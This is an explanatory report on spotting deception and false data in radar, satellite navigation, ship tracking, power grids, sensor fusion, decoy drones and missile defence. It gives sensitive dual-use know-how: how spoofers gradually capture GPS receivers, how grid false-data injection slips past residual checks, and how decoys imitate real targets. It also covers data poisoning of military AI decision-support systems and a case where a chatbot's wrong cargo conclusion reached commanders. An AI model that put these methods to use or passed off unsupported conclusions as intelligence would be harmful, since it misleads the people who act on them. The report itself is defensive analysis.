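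Real deceptions can also unfold over many moves. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, Loyola Marymount University and the US Army Research Laboratory, 2026) proposes a way to plan for this. The method uses a map of cause and effect, marked with what each side can investigate, change and misrepresent. For example, towing reflectors changes what the station finds when it checks the radar, but not how many raiders are at sea. A planning program then searches possible sequences of moves, assuming that each opponent is pursuing its own goals.

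A map like this could help a designer find where an adversary can insert false information. The paper describes no experiment, so the map's value for actual decisions is unknown. The number of sequences grows exponentially as the designer adds players and actions. Fritzen and colleagues expect the method to be more useful for general strategy, such as whether to bluff, than for detailed moves.

### How well people and software recognise deception

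#### Honest mistake or deliberate lie

In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) tested how people tell deliberate deceit from honest error. They gave 180 people in the UK a police case in which a suspect had a 10% chance of being a mob hitman. Two inspectors reported on him, each with a 95% chance of being right if honest. But there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

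If both inspectors call the suspect the hitman, which is unlikely to be true, the probability that they are lying should rise from 10% to about 52%. If both call him innocent, that probability should fall to about 1%, because honest inspectors would usually call him innocent too. If they contradict each other, it should fall to zero, because two inspectors who both know the truth and always lie would agree.

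The participants did poorly in all three cases. When both inspectors called the suspect innocent, participants on average raised their estimate of deception, and only 10% correctly said it should fall. When both called him the hitman, the estimates rose too little. When the inspectors contradicted each other, the average estimate was still 25%.

The rate of honest error also matters. If honest inspectors wrongly accused an innocent suspect 30% of the time instead of 5%, two accusations would raise the probability of deception to only about 37%. Likewise, a false report from a radar with frequent faults is weaker evidence of deception.

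Participants did better once a forensic expert and an eyewitness had given independent reports. Between 56% and 77% then gave the right direction for the change in the probability of deception, compared with a third expected by guessing, but their numerical estimates were often still far from correct. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts might do better. The case was also simpler than most real ones because the inspectors always lied, whereas a long-term deceiver may tell the truth for years to keep people's trust.

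#### Auditors looking for fraud

Professionals can also struggle to detect deception, especially when they rarely encounter it. Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases each. All the cases described real companies that had committed financial fraud, but the auditors didn't know this. Many failed to detect the frauds, but a few detected them consistently.

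Johnson and colleagues attribute the auditors' successes to habits that people learn from everyday deceptions. A successful auditor who finds an inconsistency considers what the managers want and what they could have done to get it. The researchers attribute the failures to errors in accounting knowledge that kept auditors from applying these habits to financial statements. This supports asking who gains from a report, but the assessor also needs to know the field well enough to recognise what is odd about the report.

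To test the explanation, the researchers wrote a computer model that used the same habits, and it detected the frauds. They then added each auditor's errors to the model, and the altered versions accounted for 84 of the 96 results. Some of that agreement is expected because the errors came from the auditors' own work. And because all the companies were fraudulent, the researchers couldn't measure how often a successful auditor would have accused an honest one.

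#### RAID's search for feints

RAID was tested more directly against people. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments in 2005 that used simulated city battles, each lasting about two hours. A commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought five experienced players, who controlled 20 small enemy teams. The commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID's predictions and once with those of four human experts. The enemy players weren't told which they were facing, and said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

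The enemy players attempted nine feints, moves meant to mislead the commander about their intentions. RAID identified four and the human staff three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few feints it could easily have been chance. RAID had a clearer advantage in predicting where enemy teams would go. Its average error in distance was about half the staff's.

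RAID and the staff each missed more than half the feints, even though both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. The published results also don't show how many ordinary movements RAID or the staff wrongly called feints. Without that count, a commander can't tell how much to trust a feint alert, since a program that flagged every movement would have found all nine feints.

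## Checking the source and seeking independent confirmation

Besides judging an adversary's intentions, a crew can ask where a report came from and whether anything else supports it.

### What authentication proves

Cryptographic authentication shows who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. In a digital signature scheme, the sender has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may know. The sender's software calculates a short code from the message and the private key, and the receiver uses the public key to check that the code matches the message. The check fails if even one digit of the message is altered in transit, and in practice nobody without the private key can produce a code that passes.

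Signing the data rules out some of the possible explanations for a report. Suppose that ten of the radar station's 30 deceptions were forged data on the link from the radar, and the other 20 were real reflectors at sea. Signing would stop the ten forgeries and raise the chance that a report indicates a raid from 20% to 26%. The 20 reports caused by reflectors would still arrive with valid signatures, because the radar would have detected real objects.

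A signature can't show that an honest sender was right. The 1979 training tape was already inside a trusted US warning computer, so its output could have carried a valid signature. A signature also doesn't help once an adversary controls the sender. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a car or roadside sensor in a city network. The attacker has the sensor's valid keys, so the false data passes every check.

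An adversary could also record a signed message, such as a raid warning, and transmit it again a month later with its signature still valid. The usual defence is to include the time or a running number in the signed text, so that the receiver can reject old or repeated messages. This is much less effective for signals whose arrival time is what the receiver measures, as in satellite navigation.

### How spoofing captures a navigation receiver

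A satellite navigation receiver uses signals from at least four satellites. Each satellite transmits a repeating code and a message giving its orbit and the time. The receiver measures when each signal arrives and calculates its own position and clock error from the differences. A timing error of one microsecond in a signal corresponds to a distance error of about 300 metres.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and the main civilian codes are public, so an adversary can copy the signals and overpower them. A crude spoofer drowns out the genuine signals until the receiver loses them, so that it may pick up the counterfeit when it searches again. A more careful spoofer starts with copies that line up with the genuine signals at the receiver's location, raises their power until the receiver's tracking circuits follow them, and then slowly shifts their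 timing. The receiver never loses its lock, and its reported position drifts away from the true one.

That makes spoofing harder to notice than jamming, which blocks the signals. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, warns that spoofing can produce false positions without a cockpit warning.

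#### Signal authentication

Europe's Galileo system authenticates its civilian navigation message. Each satellite sends a code calculated with a secret key, then publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message and checks it once the key arrives. To forge the code, an attacker would need the key before it was published.

A spoofer therefore can't invent orbits or times, but it can record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later. The message still passes the check. However, the signals arrive at the wrong times, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. A simple repeater makes nearby receivers report the location of the repeater's antenna. The delay also makes the receiver's clock appear to jump, so a receiver with a good independent clock can detect a long delay, though not a very short one.

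#### Inertial and other cross-checks

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation to work out how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. It uses no outside signal, so a radio spoofer can't interfere with it directly. However, its position estimate drifts, typically by around one nautical mile per hour on an airliner. After an hour without correction, it would easily expose a 20-mile jump in the satellite position, but not a gradual half-mile shift.

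Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct drift in their inertial navigation. If a spoofer shifts the reported satellite position slowly enough, the corrections carry the error into the inertial estimate, and the two then agree on the wrong position. The cross-check is more reliable if the system keeps a separate inertial estimate without satellite corrections.

IATA recommends comparing the aircraft's satellite navigation position with ground radio beacons, inertial navigation and visual references, and asking air traffic control where the aircraft is. A controller who sees the aircraft on radar has an independent measurement. However, aircraft also broadcast positions taken from satellite navigation, and IATA lists false broadcasts among the effects of spoofing. A controller who relied on a false broadcast would confirm the wrong position.

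Records of lost satellite signals don't measure how common spoofing is. Airlines in IATA's data-sharing programme recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal over 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate roughly doubled, from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57 in 2025. But jamming, a solar storm or a broken receiver may cause a lost signal, and the programme is still developing a measure of spoofing. IATA also asks airlines to rule out equipment failure before they report interference.

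Authorities on the ground may not be able to provide timely confirmation. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the Federal Aviation Administration lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it. GAO attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. Pilots there switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance.

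### Provenance and military decision support

A report has often been handled by many people or software systems before it reaches a commander. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it along the way, and by whom or what software. This record matters more as armed forces adopt AI decision-support systems, which IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers.

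Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that these systems tend to work better with more data, so there is pressure to mix military intelligence with commercial and public information, which an adversary can alter more easily. An adversary can falsify the data a system is currently reading or corrupt its training data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of reconnaissance software that misreads a battlefield because someone contaminated the terrain data used to train it.

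A poisoned source can influence a search result or a recommendation, misleading a user who never opens the source itself. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, contrasts this with propaganda, which works only if people see it. The Atlantic Council argues that such weaknesses are not fundamentally new compared with existing cyber risks, but that more now depends on the data.

A report's provenance can be lost even without an adversary. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, citing CNN, describes a near miss in 2026. An American analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings as a normal report, and sent it up the chain of command.

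Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that a chatbot had supplied its contents and misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

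This was a fault, but a deception could happen the same way. A signature on the report would have been valid, since an authorized analyst had sent it. A provenance record that separated the cargo manifest from the chatbot's conclusion would have been more useful, because it would have shown that no document or sensor supported the claim about nuclear components.

Somebody has to start a provenance record when the data first comes in. ExecutiveGov reports that 2025 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls for provenance checks during collection. A record reconstructed later may contain the same mistakes as the report. Even a complete record can't show that the first observer was right, which usually takes a separate observation.

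### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the radar station installs a thermal camera on a headland. The camera detects 95% of raids and wrongly confirms 1% of reports that are not raids. As before, the station receives 44 reports in 100,000 hours.

| | Reports | Confirmed by an independent camera | Confirmed by a camera the adversary can fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 9 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Fault | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
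| Deception | 30 | 0.30 | 27 |
| Chance of a raid if the camera confirms | | 96% | 24% |
| Chance of a raid if the camera shows nothing | | 1.3% | 5.4% |

If the camera is independent, its result leaves little doubt about whether there is a raid. Of 8.9 confirmed reports, 8.55 are raids, so a confirmation raises the chance of a raid from 20% to 96%. If the camera shows nothing, the chance falls to 1.3%, well below the original threshold of 4.8%.

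Now suppose the adversary learns about the camera and puts heaters on the reflectors, so that the camera wrongly confirms 90% of deceptions. A confirmation then raises the chance of a raid only to 24%. Seeing nothing on the camera is also less reassuring, because most deceptions now produce a confirmation. The chance of a raid in that case is 5.4%, which is still above the threshold.

With the original losses, the ships should go whatever a fooled camera shows, so that camera is useless for this decision. An independent camera would cut the total loss over the 100,000 hours from 35 to about 9, and most of the remaining loss would come from the few raids it missed. If responding to a deception instead causes a loss of 6, an independent camera would cut the total from 180 to about 11, while a fooled one would cut it only to about 171.

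The officers may not know whether the adversary can fool their camera, and they can't find out by testing it on ordinary traffic. If they think there is a one in ten chance that the adversary can, a confirmation from the camera should raise their estimate of the chance of a raid to about 74%.

If thick fog blocks the camera's view, it will detect nothing whether or not a raid is coming, so the chance of a raid stays at 20%. The lack of detections by Soviet radars in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm was equally uninformative.

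### Why several reports from one origin count as one

Odds make it easier to combine several reports. Before the camera is consulted, the odds of a raid are 9 to 35. A confirmation multiplies them by

P(confirmation if there is a raid) / P(confirmation if there is no raid) = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

which gives odds of about 24 to 1, or 96%. Another independent sensor of the same quality would multiply the odds by 95 again, to more than 2,000 to 1.

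But suppose the next confirmation comes from the harbour master, whose screen shows the same camera feed. Since that feed already appears to show a raid, his screen will show one whether or not a raid is happening. The probability of seeing a raid on his screen is 1 in either case, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and stay at 24 to 1. Confirmation from ten more people watching the same feed wouldn't change the odds either.

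Sources can also share only some of their errors. For example, another camera might detect 95% of the raids that the first camera detects, but repeat half of the first camera's false confirmations. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of a raid by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, which raises the chance from 96% to only about 98%. Two cameras from different manufacturers might share some errors if their software was trained on the same flawed images.

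In a network, it is easy to lose track of which reports share an origin. Hallyburton and Pajic describe the problem of "rumors", in which nodes unknowingly pass the same data around and the system counts it more than once. A command centre might receive one warning from the station and another from a neighbouring base that had heard it from the station. Both messages could carry valid signatures, so the centre needs to know their provenance to recognise that they describe a single observation.

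### The fake warship tracks

Ship-tracking data provided a real example in 2020 and 2021. Large ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed to help prevent collisions. Shore stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and websites publish them, but standard AIS messages carry no authentication.

In February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish navy vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman examined the data that AIS radios exchange besides position and speed, and found a pattern specific to the false tracks. A search for that pattern found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspect tracks between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021, almost all of them from NATO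 or allied countries.

A matching pattern was a good reason for suspicion, but Bergman needed evidence from outside AIS. He used images from two European satellite systems, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, and Sentinel-2 takes optical pictures. A ship that was really where AIS placed it should appear in an image of that location taken at the same time.

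He confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. Whenever the pattern indicated a fake and an image was available, no matching ship was visible. He also checked the same vessels when their AIS data looked normal, and each time found a ship in the right place. Without that check, the ships might have been missing from the images only because the satellites were bad at detecting warships.

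AIS placed the American survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. A radar image showed two fishing trawlers nearby, 27 and 35 metres long, but no sign of the 100-metre survey ship. The false track showed it entering the Baltic on 23 September, but an apparently genuine broadcast put it off Virginia four days later, too soon for it to have crossed the Atlantic.

Another set of tracks showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland on 17 September 2020. None of the ships appeared in the satellite image, and photographs and news articles showed them in port elsewhere. The BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that Britain's defence ministry later said it knew of manipulated tracks showing false positions for ships in the carrier's group.

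In the best-known case, AIS falsely showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol on 18 and 19 June 2021. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reports that the track came within two nautical miles of the base. The ships were still moored in Odessa, which USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea* puts 180 miles away. Witnesses and a live webcam showed them in port, so no satellite was needed to disprove the track.

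On 23 June, *Defender* really left Odessa and sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship's AIS broadcast showed it only about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed waters. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting, a false track could have placed it closer to shore or shown it making threatening manoeuvres.

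#### How the false positions got in

Bergman told Euronews (2021) that AIS positions can be wrong in several ways. Some faulty units consistently shift or flip the coordinates, which is easy to spot because the ships appear in the Himalayas or Antarctica. A ship may also broadcast the wrong position because it received manipulated GPS signals. Or someone may simulate the whole track and insert it into the data.

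The evidence suggests that the warships' tracks were simulated, though nobody has shown how they entered the records. Todd Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021), said it was easy to make a fake AIS signal and broadcast it around the Black Sea. But a receiver in Gdynia, Poland, apparently picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, and shore antennas usually reach no more than about 60 miles. That suggests somebody put the data into the network without broadcasting it, at least in some cases. Satellites also received none of the suspected tracks.

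The false positions appeared to come from several shore stations, so a count of receivers would have made them look well supported. Tracking sites also pass data to other providers, so a user who checked three websites might have found the same false positions on all of them. The satellite images were much better evidence because inserting data into an AIS feed doesn't change what appears in a radar image.

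Satellite imagery could not confirm or refute many suspect tracks, because Sentinel-1 covers a given part of Europe only about every other day. One track showed the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters in November 2020, but it was too brief for any image to match. Bergman doubted it because such an incursion would probably have made the news. His reasoning is sound for an investigation months later, but a crew deciding within minutes would need something like the webcam.

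### False data that fits the model

Many systems test their sensors by checking whether the readings agree. This works well against random errors, but an adversary who knows the system can introduce consistent errors.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how. A grid's control centre can't measure everything directly, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters. In a common simplified model, the readings z depend on the unknown state x through

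z = Hx + e

where H describes how the grid is connected and e is measurement error. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software concludes that some readings are bad.

A toy version has two unknown quantities, x and y, and three meters.

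| | Meter A measures x | Meter B measures y | Meter C measures x − y | Best estimate | Mismatch at each meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10 | 4 | 6 | x = 10, y = 4 | 0 |
| Attacker changes A | 13 | 4 | 6 | x = 12, y = 5 | 1 |
| Attacker changes A and C | 13 | 4 | 9 | x = 13, y = 4 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading creates a mismatch that the control centre can detect. If the attacker also changes meter C's reading to match, the readings fit perfectly, but the estimate of x is wrong by 3.

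The general attack works in the same way. The attacker picks any error c for the state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones will pass too, however large the error. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

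Liu and colleagues prove that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always do this. In the toy version m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. Real grids can be easier to attack because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed only ten to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

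The attack is harder to carry out than it looks from these numbers. The attacker has to know how the grid is currently connected. Normally only the control centre has that information, and it changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker also has to alter meters or their data, and many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The simplified model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage.

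Authentication and physical security can help if they protect the right meters. In the toy version, securing meters A and B determines both unknowns, so an attacker who changes C will create a mismatch. Liu and colleagues cite later work on how many meters a grid operator must protect to prevent the attack.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Detecting that something is wrong takes fewer sensors than working out what is true. For example, meter A measures x, meter B measures y, and meter C measures x − y. When the attacker changes only meter A, the readings are 13, 4 and 6. If A is the bad meter, x is 10 and y is 4. If B is bad, x is 13 and y is 7. If C is bad, x is 13 and y is 4. All three explanations fit the readings equally well, so the readings can't be used to identify the bad meter.

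Without measurement noise, a system that can detect corruption in any set of up to s sensors must still be able to determine the state after losing any s sensors. To recover the true state despite the corruption, it must be able to determine the state after losing any 2s. Suppose two states could each explain the readings if at most s sensors were corrupted. Removing every sensor that is corrupted under either explanation removes at most 2s sensors, and the remaining readings fit both states. If those readings are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

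When every sensor measures the same thing, the system can tolerate corruption in fewer than half of them. With five height sensors, the middle reading stays within the range of the three accurate readings even if the other two are false. If three sensors give the same false height, the middle reading will be false too. When sensors measure different things, the tolerable share can be much smaller. Ten of 1,122 meters is less than 1%.

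The rule counts sensors, but an adversary may be able to corrupt many at once. If four of the five height sensors share a data link, anyone who breaks into the link controls the majority. Noise makes deception harder to detect, because a slightly false reading can pass for ordinary error. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker can do additional damage by exploiting the error that a power grid's test normally tolerates.

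### Weighting sensors by trust

A system with some reason to trust certain sensors more than others doesn't have to weight them equally. Hallyburton and Pajic note that some earlier methods failed once more than half the sensors were corrupted, and argue that prior information can reduce the number of uncorrupted sensors needed. A few well-guarded sensors could outweigh many of unknown reliability.

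MATE is a method for cars and roadside sensors that send a central computer lists of the objects they detect. The computer combines the lists into one picture and compares each list with it. A sensor gains trust for reporting objects that trusted sensors also report. It loses trust for missing an object it should have seen or for reporting one that others should have seen but didn't. To avoid penalising a sensor whose view is blocked by a lorry, the software uses the sensor's laser scans to work out what it could see at that moment.

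The trust score works like a running count of agreements and contradictions. A sensor with nine agreements and one contradiction has a score of 9/10, or 90%. Three more contradictions would lower it to 9/13, or 69%. Hallyburton and Pajic also let contradictions count for more, so that trust falls faster than it builds. If each of those three extra contradictions counted triple, the score would fall to 47%. The computer gives low-scoring sensors less influence over an object's estimated position. Without new evidence, the scores can drift back towards their starting values.

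Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in a driving simulator, with four sensors around each of several busy junctions. Attackers added fake objects, hid real ones, or moved them. They report that the method removed 94% of the tracking error the attacks added and identified compromised sensors with nearly 90% accuracy. However, the simulated attackers did not study the trust scores to find ways around them.

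An adversary who controls a sensor could have it report accurately for months, build up a high trust score, and then send one false report when it mattered. Making trust fade over time limits this but doesn't prevent it, since the sensor can keep earning trust until the day of the attack. The method also assumes that the central computer hasn't been compromised and that the sensors' views overlap. If most of the sensors that can see an area send coordinated false reports, and the system has no prior reason to trust the others, the sensors reporting truthfully will lose trust.

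Trust-weighting can also suppress a true warning. When only one sensor detects a real raider, its report looks much like a false one, particularly if the other sensors should have had a clear view. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that the computer flag a distrusted object and keep tracking it instead of deleting it, so that later evidence can restore trust in the sensor that reported it.

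## Handling floods of decoys and false alerts

A defender can judge each report fairly well and still run out of missiles, or of staff to read alerts, before reaching the real threats. The cost threshold for a single report applies only when the defender is able to respond. An adversary can send so many fakes that the defender can't respond to every report that meets the threshold and has to choose among them.

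### How a flood overwhelms a fairly good classifier

Suppose 10 armed drones and 30 decoys approach a city with 10 interceptors that always destroy their targets. A quarter of the targets are armed, so a defender firing at random would destroy 2.5 armed drones on average.

If a defender faces 10 armed drones and 30 decoys, a classifier that flags 90% of armed drones and 20% of decoys will flag nine armed drones and six decoys. Ten interceptors can cover two-thirds of those 15 targets, so the defender engages six armed drones on average. If the adversary sends 60 more decoys, the classifier's error rates stay the same, but it flags 18 decoys alongside the nine armed drones. Ten interceptors can cover only 37% of those 27 targets.

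| Method | Decoys sent | Decoys flagged | Armed drones flagged | Armed drones engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at random | 30 | | | 2.5 |
| Original classifier | 30 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Firing at random | 90 | | | 1 |
| Original classifier | 90 | 18 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Classifier that flags every armed drone | 90 | 18 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Classifier that flags 6.7% of decoys | 90 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Getting better at recognising armed drones hardly helps. Because the number of decoys has tripled, the defender has to cut the share of decoys flagged from 20% to 6.7% to get back to six. This is the same base-rate problem as in intrusion detection, except that here the adversary sets the base rate.

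### What decoys imitate

A radar classifies a target largely by its movement and the strength of its echo. A small foam drone reflects little, but a Luneburg lens can make it look much bigger. The lens is a layered ball that focuses incoming radio waves onto a reflector at its back, which returns them toward the radar. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, by a veteran of the fighting in Ukraine who founded a decoy company, describes how Russia uses the lens on two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. The lens makes their echo similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat them as threats.

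An infrared sensor measures radiated heat, which a decoy can imitate with a heater or a suitable coating. An image classifier compares a picture with patterns it has learned from labelled examples, so a decoy's outline and markings need only be as accurate as the camera can detect. Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, reports that ground decoys closely resemble real equipment at normal operating distances. Drone operators respond by comparing readings from several sensors, watching how the object behaves, and checking it against databases.

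An object's appearance is usually easy to fake, but its weight, speed and behaviour over time tend to be hard to fake because the decoy has to do some of what the real object does. A decoy that matched a jet-powered drone's speed, for example, would need a comparable engine.

Decoys that imitate a real target on several sensors at once also cost more. According to War on the Rocks, high-end inflatable armoured vehicles sell for $10,000 to $100,000. Losing one to a Javelin anti-tank missile, which cost the US military about $217,000 in 2021, is a reasonable trade, but losing one to a small attack drone that costs $400 before its explosive and special sensors is a poor one.

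### Decoy drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of strike drones in September 2025. Using those figures, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 launches in December 2025, which leaves about 40% as decoys. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 38% for the same month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that 4,335 of 6,583 drones in April 2026 were strike drones, so about 34% were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) puts the share in May at 30–40%.

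The decoy maker's article in War on the Rocks puts the share of decoys at 50%, which is too high for a monthly average in this period but not for some large raids. On the night of 5–6 December, 353 of 653 drones were decoys, according to Anokhin's figures. Over a whole month, though, most drones were armed, so firing at random would have worked better than in the example.

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives a price of $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera decoy and $50,000 to $70,000 for an armed Shahed. At those prices, the 60 extra decoys in the example would cost about $150,000, as much as two and a half armed drones. With the original classifier, 6.7 armed drones would get through if the attacker bought the decoys, compared with 6.0 if it spent the same money on more armed drones. If the classifier flagged only 6.7% of decoys, about four armed drones would get through either way.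 A better classifier can therefore make decoys a poor purchase even if it is imperfect.

A suspected decoy can still do harm if defenders let it pass. A Ukrainian air force spokesman, quoted in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, warned that decoys may carry explosives. Militarnyi reports that some carry equipment that helps locate Ukrainian radars. UNITED24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (2026) describes one fitted to carry a smaller attack drone. Russia also makes armed drones look more dangerous by adding dummy air-to-air missiles. A defence adviser quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* thinks the dummies are there to scare off aircraft and draw interceptor crews.

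Ukraine has countered the slower drones mainly with a cheaper interceptor, the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500. Western surface-to-air missiles cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. One Sting for each of the 100 targets in the larger raid would cost about $250,000 in total.

These interceptors also give the operator another look at the target. Moskalenko (2026) explains in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* that radar guides the interceptor to the right area, but the operator has to identify the target through a camera, which is much harder in low cloud, fog and rain. In good conditions, the method worked well enough for Ukraine to stop 90–95% of ordinary Shaheds.

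Russia then launched more jet-powered drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) count about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July in *A war of drones*. These drones can exceed 800 km/h, but crews had built their interceptors for drones flying at up to 200 km/h. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of launches in the last full week of November. Ukraine stopped 77% of them, compared with 91% of the other drones, including decoys.

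The decoy share may have fallen as a result. Owl Insight, an anonymous newsletter, estimates in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) that Russia probably used few decoys in November, but it gives no count. However, UNIAN's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по Україні* (2026), citing the Institute for the Study of War, suggests that Russia could return to huge waves if Ukraine learns to destroy jet-powered drones in large numbers.

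### Warheads and balloons in space

Telling decoys from weapons is much harder in missile defence. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space for perhaps 20 to 30 minutes. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system tries to hit the warhead while it coasts, but first has to distinguish it from spent rocket stages, debris and decoys, a task called midcourse discrimination.

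The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why decoys are hard to tell from warheads. In a near-vacuum, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A balloon of aluminium-coated plastic can also match the warhead's appearance on radar, infrared and visible-light sensors. An adversary can even put the warhead inside a balloon, so the defender has to find one balloon among many.

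Air resistance would separate light objects from heavy ones, but only once they re-enter the atmosphere. *The Golden Dome Proposal*, a set of slides by the study's chair, Lamb (2026), puts that final phase at about 30 seconds. A defender who waits until then needs interceptors very close to everything worth protecting.

The midcourse system has 44 interceptors, and its operators would fire four or five at each object they couldn't rule out. At four per object, one missile that released a warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all 44. The American Physical Society points out that firing several interceptors at one target helps only if they fail independently, which they don't if they all aim at the same decoy. Firing one and checking the result before firing another would save some interceptors, but the satellite sensors for confirming hits were not built to tell a destroyed warhead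 from a destroyed decoy.

Flight tests provide little reassurance. The system hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests between 1999 and the report's 2025 revision. When tests included decoys, the testers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to look for that difference. As of 2021, no test had included the more complex countermeasures an enemy might use.

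The physicists conclude that telling warheads from decoys will remain an unsolved problem even if a new interceptor fixes the old reliability problems. The new design carries several kill vehicles, the parts that collide with targets, so it can attack more objects but is no better at choosing among them. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive about easy cases, and finds that the system has a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition of the physicists' study.

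### Alert floods that hide an intrusion

An attacker can also overwhelm security analysts with alerts at very little expense. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operators give too little attention to the one from the temperature sensor. Earlier researchers had built tools that set off false alarms by generating traffic to match a detector's rules.

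Many systems rank alerts before anyone reads them. RADAMS (Resilient and Adaptive Data-driven alert and Attention Management Strategy) also models the operator's attention. In the model, the operator works best under moderate stress, a pattern psychologists call the Yerkes–Dodson law, and becomes less efficient when new alerts exceed a certain number. An alert that needs 10 minutes of full attention takes 20 minutes at half efficiency, which is too long if a response is useful only within 15 minutes.

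The software works as follows:

1. It labels each alert by features such as its source, its urgency, how hard it is to inspect, and how much damage the attack could do.
2. When the operator opens an alert, the software makes the next few alerts less noticeable, for example by muting the sound or using a pale colour. How many it quiets depends on the label of the alert being inspected.
3. It records whether the operator dismissed the alert as a feint, escalated it as a real attack, or failed to finish.
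4. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the number of quieted alerts so as to lower the long-run cost of unfinished and ignored alerts.

The operator can still open a quieted alert, and uninspected alerts go into a queue for later. But the operator is less likely to notice a real attack in time if its alert was quieted. The best number of alerts to quiet therefore balances the need to finish one inspection against the risk of missing the next alert.

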